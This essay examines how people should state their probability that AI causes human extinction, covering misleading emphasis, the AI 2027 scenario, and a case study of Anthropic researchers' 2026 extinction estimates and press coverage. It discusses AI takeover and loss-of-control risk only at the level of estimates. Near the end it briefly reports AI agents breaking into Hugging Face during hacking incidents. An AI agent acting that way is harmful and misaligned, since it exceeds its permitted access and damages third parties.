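Other people can use the same argument against her. About 60 million people die every year, so someone who believes that AI will soon cure most diseases could calculate that each year of delay causes tens of millions of deaths. If the stakes justify Ruth saying 50% when she believes 10%, they also justify him saying 0.1% when he believes 5%. Ruth could reply that her cause is the right one, but he could say the same about his. Listeners who realise that both of them reason this way will stop believing either, and will probably trust honest speakers less too.

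Saul's view is also a problem for anyone who would imply 50% but wouldn't say it. If the stakes are high enough to justify giving people a false belief, it is hard to see why they wouldn't also justify lying. A campaigner who would be ashamed to state a false number should be wary of leading people to believe it in other ways.

The argument therefore has some force in an emergency, when there is no time to explain and the lie will almost certainly work. It has much less force for a public campaign that lasts for years and depends on people continuing to listen.

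### Understatement

The same test applies to speakers who make extinction sound less likely than they think it is. Suppose an executive also puts the chance at 10%, but tells a parliamentary committee that AI "raises some challenges we will need to manage". A reasonable lawmaker would conclude that the executive thinks the chance is close to zero. The executive can foresee that, and could correct it as easily as Ruth could. If Coxon is right about how executives choose their phrases, some of this understatement is deliberate.

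True statements can understate a risk as easily as they can exaggerate it. In Rogers and colleagues' standard example of a palter, a seller who expects flat sales next year answers a question about them by saying that sales have grown for ten years. An executive who answers a question about future AI by saying that no model has ever caused a mass-casualty disaster misleads in the same way if he thinks the next few might.

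Talking about something other than one's main worry isn't misleading in itself. Readers can infer little about an author's view of extinction from an article about AI and jobs, and campaigners who think extinction likely may choose to write about jobs because voters find that topic more compelling. An author would mislead people if an interviewer asked what worried him most and he answered "jobs" when extinction worried him more.

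Some advocates think the public already underestimates the danger. That may be a reason to talk about extinction more often, but it doesn't make it acceptable to give a false impression of one's own view in either direction.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement contains no probability. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei were among the hundreds who signed it.

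A reasonable reader would conclude that the signatories think the risk is serious enough to deserve a great deal of effort, and this is presumably true of nearly all of them. The comparison with nuclear war helps make the statement a clear warning, because most people who want governments to prevent nuclear war don't expect it to happen.

Adding a number would also have been harder than it is for Ruth, because no single figure would have matched every signatory's view. The organisers could have collected estimates and published the range, but people who were willing to sign one sentence might not have wanted to give a number. So the statement passes the test, although it doesn't distinguish someone who puts the risk at 1% from someone who puts it at 90%.

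Citing the statement as evidence that leading scientists *expect* extinction misuses it. Signatories who see this happening are in much the same position as Mebane. In an interview or an article of their own, they can easily give a number for how likely they think extinction is, and the statement is no excuse for leaving it out.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone in 2030. Most of the evidence that people misunderstood the story concerns the date in its title rather than the probability of extinction.

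The key event in the story is the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. In the AI Futures Project's war game based on the story, an American company has just built one in April 2027. The medians below, for two of the story's authors, come from Eli Lifland's replies to a critic and from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

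| | Superhuman coder | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The story | Early 2027 | Later in 2027 |
| Median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author | Early 2028 | 2028 |
| Median of Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2031 |

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published with the story, disclosed this. It gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 from different forecasters, and showed 2027 as one of the most likely years in every model. Lifland's range for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

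A year can be the most likely one for an event even if the event will probably come later. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 7% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but she gives only a 23% chance that the event will happen by the end of that year, and her median is 2030.

A critic wrote in *Comments on AI 2027* that it was odd for AI 2027 to have a date in its title that its authors didn't believe. Lifland replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for every author. Each gave at least about a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by then, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. Lifland said 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started. When that median moved, they kept the date, partly because changing it would have taken a lot of work on a project that had already lasted over a year, and partly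 because 2027 seemed about as easy to justify as 2028. He sympathised with the worry that they would lose credibility if 2027 passed without a superhuman coder.

There is a fair case for writing the story this way. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team thought there were no good scenarios that really tried to play events all the way through. A story that does this needs dates. One commenter added that the details of a precise story can be useful even if its dates are wrong, because readers can apply them to other possible futures.

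But most readers would take the title to mean that the authors expected these events in 2027. The opening, which a blog reposted as *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), encourages this reading by starting with "We predict" and calling the story "our best guess". Journalists read it the same way. In January 2026, Inc. ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", although even the story's worst ending doesn't put extinction in that year.

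The authors responded to such headlines in their clarification that month, saying they had emphasised their uncertainty several times in the original and had since added a paragraph about it to the foreword. They conceded that they "didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently", the mode being the most likely year. They could easily have added a line under the title giving each author's median in April 2025, and the misunderstanding was foreseeable.

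The fault is therefore real but fairly small, and it varies between the authors. Kokotajlo gave nearly even odds to the date in the title, so readers who thought he expected it weren't far wrong. Readers who thought the same of Lifland were much further from his view, since he thought it would probably take at least three years longer. Inc. is mostly responsible for its own headline.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

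The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, matches what they believe, but readers may still miss the "if". They wrote it to persuade governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. An author who was nearly certain of the title's claim but gave governments a 50% chance of succeeding would put the overall chance of extinction at around 50%. A journalist who reports that such an author gives humanity no chance has left out the condition.

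Some people who recommended the book don't share its authors' confidence. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended it as an account of risks that advanced AI *could* pose. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that current AI development would lead to human extinction, though he admitted that this might be a failure of imagination. He still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

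People who recommend a book on its cover normally mean that it is worth reading, not that everything in it is true. But a page of praise from eminent people under that title could easily make someone browsing in a bookshop think that they all expect everyone to die. Shanahan prevented this in his own case with half a sentence. If Ruth's publisher friends asked her for a recommendation, she could write that she thinks the authors are far too confident, that she puts the chance of extinction at one in ten, and that people should read the book anyway.

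## How to state one's own probability

Ruth could fix her article by giving a number, but she would need to explain what it means. If she writes only "my p(doom) is 10%", readers still won't know what she thinks might happen, by when, or what she is assuming about everyone else's behaviour.

### One belief, several numbers

Anyone stating a probability should first specify the event. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) invented a conversation that shows why. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning the chance that AI takes power away from humanity. Bob thinks such a takeover is 95% likely, but he takes "doom" to mean everyone dying, so he answers 5%, and Alice concludes that he is an optimist.

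The number also depends on the time limit. If Ruth means a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and the risk is the same every year, then:

yearly risk = 1 − 0.9<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 1.05%

At that rate the risk over a century would be about 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). If she means 10% over the whole century, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. A reader who doesn't know which she means could misjudge the yearly risk by a factor of ten.

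The constant rate is only a simplifying assumption. Ruth may think there is no risk for five years, because nobody will have built anything dangerous enough, and an equal risk of about 2.1% in each of the next five. A journalist who converted her 10% into "a 1% chance this year" would then misreport her view. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that someone who expects today's methods to fail, but thinks their replacement will be hard to control, could give a high number for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

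Then there are the conditions. Suppose Ruth gives a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, within the decade. She gives a 25% chance that it kills everyone if somebody does. Ignoring other ways AI might cause extinction:

overall chance = 40% × 25% = 10%

Asked how dangerous superintelligence is, she should say 25%. Asked how likely AI is to kill everyone by the deadline, she should say 10%.

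Ruth's 10% also includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that they slow AI development down, and thinks the risk of extinction is 3% if they do and 13% if they don't. That makes 10% overall (0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 13%). But a voter deciding whether to support a slowdown needs the 3% and the 13%, since the gap between them shows how much Ruth thinks a slowdown would help.

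Ruth may also have adjusted her estimate towards other people's. She might say 20% based on the arguments alone, then lower it to 10% because people she respects are less worried. The adjusted number may well be more accurate, but averaging several such numbers as if they were independent can mislead. Suppose a famous professor says 20% and nine colleagues would each say 4% on their own. The average is 5.6%. If each colleague first moves halfway towards the professor, they all say 12%, and the average rises to 12.8% although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

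The last component is the range of doubt, which shows how far the speaker's number might move, something a single probability leaves out. Ruth might be fairly sure that 10% is about right. A colleague might think it 90% likely that the danger is small, with a 1% chance of extinction, and 10% likely that it is enormous, with a 91% chance. His overall credence is also 10% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%). Research that showed whether the danger is small or enormous would move his credence to 1% or 91% but hardly change hers, so he has more reason to pay for it.

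In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the probability of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. But Bates warns that a single average is misleading when the probabilities behind it are uncertain by factors of ten or a hundred, and would rather show readers the whole distribution.

### A disclosure for Ruth

Here is an invented example of the difference all this makes. The bare claim is "My p(doom) is 10%." The full version might be:

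> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036. I get that from a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by then, and a 25% chance that it kills us all if they do. I'm assuming governments do little to slow this down. If they seriously slowed it down, I'd say 3%. On the arguments alone I'd say closer to 20%, but many well-informed people are less worried than I am, so I've lowered my estimate. A good argument could move me anywhere between 2% and 30%. I'm not counting futures in which AI takes control and people survive.

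That is about a hundred words, which is fine for an article but too long for a headline. The short version should keep the event, the number and the deadline: "There's about a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years." If she has room for one more sentence, she should probably add the condition rather than the range, because people can learn from it whether anything they do will matter.

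### Words, numbers and trust

If Ruth avoids numbers and calls extinction "unlikely but possible", people may misunderstand her. The experiments on sea level showed that people tend to overestimate what is "possible" and to treat "unlikely" outcomes as almost ruled out. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends that most people say "somewhere between X and Y%" instead, because people mean different things by words like "probably not". It also warns against giving a more precise number than one's record of judgement supports.

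People often compromise by using a word and a number together, and the order matters. In 2018 Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark published experiments in which people read forecasts about hazards such as volcanic eruptions. When the word came first, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", many people still picked an outcome beyond anything in the data, much as they did when they saw the word alone. Fewer did so when the number came first. The experiments weren't about personal beliefs, but they give Ruth a reason to write "10%, which is unlikely", with the number first, or to leave the word out.

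Numbers can confuse people too. Lina Khan, while she was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said her p(doom) was *only* 15% and that this made her a techno-optimist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University tell this story in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, and think an optimist's number should be about a thousand times lower. Khan's remark is a good reason to add "and that is too high" after "one chance in ten", because some listeners will otherwise find 10% reassuring.

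Campaigners may also worry that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) reviewed what they called a limited literature and found some evidence that openness about uncertainty doesn't necessarily put audiences off, though the effect varies with the person and the format. In 2020 several of the same researchers reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

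All this concerned facts that somebody could in principle check, such as how many tigers live in India. Nobody can check a range of 2% to 30% for the end of humanity in the same way, and some readers will conclude that Ruth is guessing. They will be more or less right, and she can say so herself. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. A covered coin has a 50% chance of showing heads, but someone who suspects that a trickster supplied it should have little confidence in that figure. Hinton disclosed both kinds of uncertainty when, after giving his estimate of 10% to 20%, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

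### The case for candour

Soares argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people worried about AI should say what they actually believe, "loudly and often". He thinks listeners pick up on embarrassment, so a speaker who acts ashamed of her concern encourages them to see it as shameful. He particularly criticises people who fear superintelligence but talk about something milder because it sounds more respectable. At a dinner with an elected official, he writes, the boldest claim from the other guests was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

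Soares's main evidence is the reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for a book with such a title. But Soares himself says that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Also, nobody sent a more cautious book to a similar group for comparison.

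He also openly describes a case that could support either side. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, but it was vetoed. Soares had urged the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One drafter concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to protect big companies from competition, because they assumed a bill meant to prevent extinction would require more than reports.

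None of this is an argument for giving numbers. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares complains that people who have spent years arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% sound unsure in front of officials, when they could confidently say that the race to superintelligence is reckless. He offers "this is your most likely cause of death" as an example of courageous wording, for those who believe it.

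Ruth could almost say that. Far fewer than 10% of healthy thirty-year-olds die of anything in the next ten years, so on her numbers AI is the most likely cause of death for a thirty-year-old over that period. But a thirty-year-old who heard this without the 10% figure might well conclude that AI will probably kill him. A speaker can be courageous in Soares's sense and still mislead people, and one with a moderate credence needs to include the number in the kind of sentence Soares recommends.

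A commenter who doesn't believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence suggested a version of the advice that suits Ruth better. A speaker should find the claim she is confident about, perhaps that the threat is real and society should do more about it, and state it without apology. Soares adds that someone whose number is low only because she expects humanity to change course should still say what she expects to happen if it doesn't. Otherwise her low number would hide most of what she thinks.

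A more general reason to disclose a probability is that leaving out a number because it is uncertain can mislead people, just as including it can. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) discusses a climate report whose sea level projections were incomplete because it was very uncertain whether the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might disintegrate. Some readers may have underestimated the danger as a result.

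They propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and stating how uncertain the conclusions are. They argue that some of these matter in themselves, while others matter only because they are useful and can be traded off against one another. Ruth's hundred words are more precise than "one in ten", but she can reasonably give up some precision because the shorter version is more relevant to someone reading on a phone. Hugh Desmond, of KU Leuven and the University of Antwerp, draws on the Covid-19 pandemic to add a risk to Schneider's bind, which is that an expert who plays down uncertainty to get people to act is in trouble if the advice turns out to be wrong.

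### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should give these numbers no weight. They argue that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to allow a similar estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, even though nobody has watched one hit, because they have physics and records of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at practically zero.

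A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every smaller risk. Telling from their scores which is better, with 95% confidence, would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overestimate rare disasters by a factor of a thousand and still have an excellent record.

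This objection is strong against a forecaster who says 1% when the truth may be one in a million, but weaker against one who says 10%. By the formula in their footnote, it would take roughly ten thousand forecasts under the first rule to expose a forecaster who never goes below 10%. That is still more than most people ever make, and someone who predicts elections well may not be good at predicting AI.

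Their political argument doesn't depend on this arithmetic. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes an explanation to everyone who loses out, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% isn't one.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. One reader of the essay objected that, given the uncertainty, those policies should also do good if the risk turns out to be high. That seems right, because an unknown probability isn't the same as a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify it. But that is a view about who has the burden of proof, and it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

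Ruth has a better reply. Her 10% can be nearly worthless as a measurement of the danger and still accurately report what she thinks. If she withholds it, her readers will just guess at it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to withhold it, and Ruth should give that explanation anyway. But if they are right, she can't give a minister her 10% as the input for a cost-benefit analysis and expect the minister to rely on the result.

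### Objections to p(doom)

Some of the sharpest critics of p(doom) think the danger is extreme. Yudkowsky is one of them, and *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his five complaints. He argues that the number should depend on what people do about the danger, and that two people with the same number may have very different ideas of how AI works. He adds that forcing an intuition into a percentage may distort it, and that most people have never had the training to give one meaningfully. Finally, he says that in practice people use the number as a sort of astrological sign.

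Several of these objections are to bare numbers, and Ruth's longer disclosure answers the first two. The last is harder to answer, because a number can come to mark someone as a member of a group, however carefully they define it.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. This asks directly what they want done, but commenters raised several objections. One asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty and an American regulation are very different. Another asked whether "prevent" means cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. The answer also doesn't show how likely the speaker thinks extinction is, which is what Ruth's readers are trying to work out.

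King proposes dropping percentages with general audiences. He argues that people find explicit probabilities strange and will reject both the unfamiliar way of talking and the unfamiliar danger. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change mostly kept their estimates for academic settings, so he suggests plain phrases such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." A commenter replied that people can answer that all technologies are risky but everyone is still here, which is hard to rebut without talking about probability. King may be right about tactics, but someone who puts the risk at 2% could use his phrase as easily as someone who puts it at 90%, so it doesn't solve Ruth's problem.

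*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends asking people for a probability because it makes it easy to ask "why?" next, and the reasons are the interesting part. The author's own figure is about 80%, with most of the remaining 20% coming from the possibility that the US government prevents anyone from building superintelligence until they can do it safely. The author also admits to being badly calibrated on such questions. In a few lines, readers learn what the estimate mainly depends on and that it may be unreliable.

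A speaker can also state a threshold. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* says a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe seems more than enough to justify trying to pause AI, and that differences above that level rarely affect what to do. Stating a threshold helps explain a policy, as Nanda's 1% did. But a threshold is a claim about how much risk is acceptable, and readers may easily mistake it for an estimate of the risk.

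Ruth could instead report the spread of expert views by saying that published estimates run from under 0.01% to over 99%. This is better than quoting only a median, which can make a wide disagreement look like a finding. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that surveying researchers and publishing the totals misinforms people, because the respondents may all share the same biases. A spread at least shows how little they agree. But readers can't tell from it what Ruth thinks, so it works best straight after her own number, where it shows how many informed people would dispute her view.

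### Where the number goes

Suppose Ruth publishes her full disclosure on her website and links to it from the article. Of every hundred people who see the headline, perhaps twenty open the article and one follows the link (these figures are invented but plausible). The disclosure then corrects only that one reader. It also lets a journalist check what she believes, which has some value, but it doesn't usefully correct the headline.

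Moving the probability into the body of the article would reach the twenty who read that far, but it may not fully undo a misleading headline. In 2014 the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and his colleagues found that slanted headlines affected what participants remembered and inferred from news articles, even though they had read the articles.

Caveats also tend to disappear as a claim moves from specialists to the public. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. The original, unpublished intelligence assessments contained warnings that the evidence was limited. The published dossier omitted some of those warnings and made others less clear. An official review found no deliberate distortion but called this a serious weakness. The people who wrote the original caveats could truthfully say they had disclosed their doubts, but their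 disclosure didn't help the public.

The European Food Safety Authority tries to avoid this by writing for several audiences. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) gives the authority's staff separate instructions for writing to beginners, informed readers and specialists, so that the uncertainty appears in the news story as well as the technical report. Ruth can do the same with less effort. Her headline could read "I estimate a one in ten chance that AI kills us all", the opening could add the deadline and the main condition, and the rest could go further down. If an editor insists on the original headline, Ruth can ask for the number in the line beneath it.

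She should also put the 10% in the same sentence as the word "extinction". People who quote her will usually take one sentence, and they may leave the number out if it is in the next one.

### When silence is acceptable

Some people don't have a number to disclose. When an interviewer asked Nanda for his p(doom), he declined, saying that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". He has given estimates at other times, so he evidently doesn't think answering is always wrong. His refusal was reasonable because he explained why he had no answer, and a listener couldn't mistake that for a high or low number.

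A speaker's estimate may be so unstable that any single figure would mislead. If Ruth said 2% after a good week and 40% after a bad one, saying "10%" would suggest a settled opinion that she doesn't have. Scientific bodies face the same problem, and Hart and colleagues list "inconclusive assessment" as one of eight ways the Authority's scientists can express uncertainty, alongside precise and approximate probabilities.

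Even a speaker with no stable number can usually answer some rough questions, such as whether she thinks extinction is more likely than not, or whether she would be surprised to learn that the chance had been below one in a hundred. Someone whose estimate varies between 2% and 40% can honestly say, "I can't give you a figure, but I don't expect extinction, and I can't call the risk negligible." That is enough to keep readers from concluding that she expects extinction.

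Speakers who haven't raised the subject of extinction can also keep their probability to themselves, but Ruth has less excuse because she chose the headline. If she is confident enough to tell strangers that AI could kill everyone on Earth, she can at least tell them whether she expects it to.

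## What happened when an Anthropic researcher gave a number in September 2026

Ruth is invented, but in September 2026 a real researcher did much of what she should have done. He told the public how likely he thought extinction was, and the number frightened people.

### The posts

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of what he wrote. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", but he didn't give a probability. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and alleged that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press.

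Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), soon replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up post, he said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

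Samuel Marks, who runs an oversight team at Anthropic, then posted his own thread. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that Marks was speaking for himself, not the company. Anthropic declined to comment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

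### What Hubinger disclosed

Hubinger's first post specified the event, since "kill all humans" can only mean extinction. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, gave him credit for this, although Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. Hubinger's post also gave a deadline and made clear that the number was his own.

The ">" makes the number a minimum, so someone who puts the risk at 11% or at 90% could have written the post. But readers will expect Hubinger's actual estimate to be fairly close to the minimum, because if he thought the chance was 60%, he would probably have written ">50%". A reasonable reader would guess something like 10% to 20%. He could have made his estimate clear by giving a range.

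Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, to 2036, while Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger opened by saying that Coxon was correct, so readers could easily combine the two statements and conclude that he put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* similarly combined the deadlines when it reported that all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

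Hubinger clarified in a follow-up post that the 10% was about future systems, not the chatbots readers were already using. But he didn't say what he was assuming governments and companies would do, so his number could be an overall estimate that allows for a slowdown, or the risk if everyone carries on as now. He gave the lack of a plan as a reason for concern, but didn't explain why he chose 10% rather than 2% or 40%.

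Hubinger does well on the test for misleading emphasis. Readers of his first post would get a roughly correct idea of his credence, provided he meant something near the minimum.

### How the press carried the number

Hubinger's most quotable sentence, about killing all humans, doesn't include the number. The next sentence does, but it refers to extinction only as "it" and so makes little sense by itself. Headline writers mostly chose the first sentence.

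Axios, Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* and BOL News' *Anthropic researcher warns AI could wipe out human within a decade* all left the probability out of the headline and gave it in the text. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* made the claim sound more certain, with a headline about companies being unable to act "despite knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. Its opening paragraph called Hubinger's statement a "prediction", and the figure came further down.

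Local news site SFist did put the probability in its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), but dropped the "greater than", which turned a minimum into an estimate. IBTimes Australia kept "Over 10% Odds" in its headline. SFist's summary also says the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger didn't say that in either of his posts, and the added condition could lead readers to think his overall estimate is lower than 10%.

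More outlets than one might expect included the statement that present models pose little risk, among them SFist, IBTimes Australia, Outlook India, Financial Express and BOL News. Financial Express was the most careful, also explaining that the figure was Hubinger's personal view and not an official Anthropic estimate. Nolan's article and Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* gave the 10% figure without the statement. Axios also left the statement out, but said that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat.

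These reports show that a speaker can state his probability and still end up with Ruth's headline, though they are only a few of many and can't show how often the press got it right. If Hubinger had written "I think there's a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years", an editor would have had to deliberately cut the number.

### Alarm at 10%

A low number can alarm people, though Ruth might expect it to calm them. On 9 September the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's estimate on *Newsnight*. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, and said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Derbyshire repeated this back to check she had understood, and when he said yes, she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

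She had just repeated Hinton's number correctly, so her reaction can't have come from thinking it was higher. Axios offers a better explanation: almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. The comparison is fair, and it preserves Hubinger's distinction between present and future models. Axios adds that inside an AI company, the same 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

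Politicians were alarmed too. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Hinton's outlook is less bleak than the *Newsnight* exchange might suggest. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he told the Guardian that autumn that he didn't consider himself a "doomer" and still believed AI could bring humanity a bright future, though people might turn out to have been better off without it.

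### Christiano's support

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, also backed the warning. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) treated this as support for Hubinger's warning. Christiano did support taking the danger seriously, but his statement was conditional, referred to most people dying rather than everyone, and gave no probability.

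He was more specific in a series of lectures in November. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and easily as they can. Christiano hopes people will do better, but he thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

One person could hold both this view and Hubinger's 10% estimate, although this view sounds far more pessimistic. To use invented numbers, if there is a 40% chance that people build AI this recklessly, a 50% chance of takeover if they do, and a 50% chance that a takeover kills everyone, then the chance of extinction is 10% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), before counting the risk in more careful futures. Nobody can tell whether Hubinger and Christiano disagree without knowing Hubinger's assumptions.

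### Suspicions of marketing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and some people suspected that the warnings were part of the sales effort. The theory is that a technology capable of killing everyone must be powerful, and so worth a lot of money. IBTimes Australia reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told BBC radio she was "shocked" and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Critics also told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

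Hall then asked investors not to put money into a company with such values. If the posts were marketing, they had the opposite effect on her. They could still have been marketing, since an advertisement can put some people off, but it would be unusual for a company to try to attract investors by saying it has no plan for its most important safety problem.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gained nothing from raising the company's value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which caused him trouble later. At a Stanford University event on 9 November, he called them "blood money" but said he was keeping them because "I like money, bro". The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations.

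The same article says Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November, and that it ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion. These figures don't settle whether the warnings helped or hurt, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without the warnings. A commercial motive wouldn't make Hubinger's number false either. It would be a reason to doubt that the number was his real estimate, but safety researchers with nothing to sell have given similar figures for years.

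### Newport's criticism

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, was angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that Anthropic's staff claimed to be building a weapon of mass destruction that they "likely can't prevent" themselves from accidentally deploying. He added that they had declared no interest in stopping, although neither of the posts he quoted from Hubinger and Marks contains such a declaration.

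Hubinger had said "more than 10%", which is a long way from "likely". Newport may have been thinking of the admission that Anthropic had no plan, from which someone could reasonably infer worse odds than Hubinger gave. Still, readers who learned about the post from Newport's opening could think Hubinger was far more pessimistic than his number suggests, unless they paid attention to the quotation.

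Newport also had a technical objection. He thought Hubinger probably meant AI agents like those behind that summer's hacking incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents had hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run for days unsupervised. Newport doubted that such agents could become superintelligent by themselves, but thought companies should stop making them more powerful because they could still do great harm. He thought this would cost the companies almost nothing, since customers mostly wanted other products.

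Newport's proposal may well be sensible, but it addresses a different fear from Hubinger's. Hubinger wrote in a separate follow-up post that present models posed little risk and that his worry was superintelligence. Newport quoted the 10% but not the follow-up, which could have corrected him.

### No instructions

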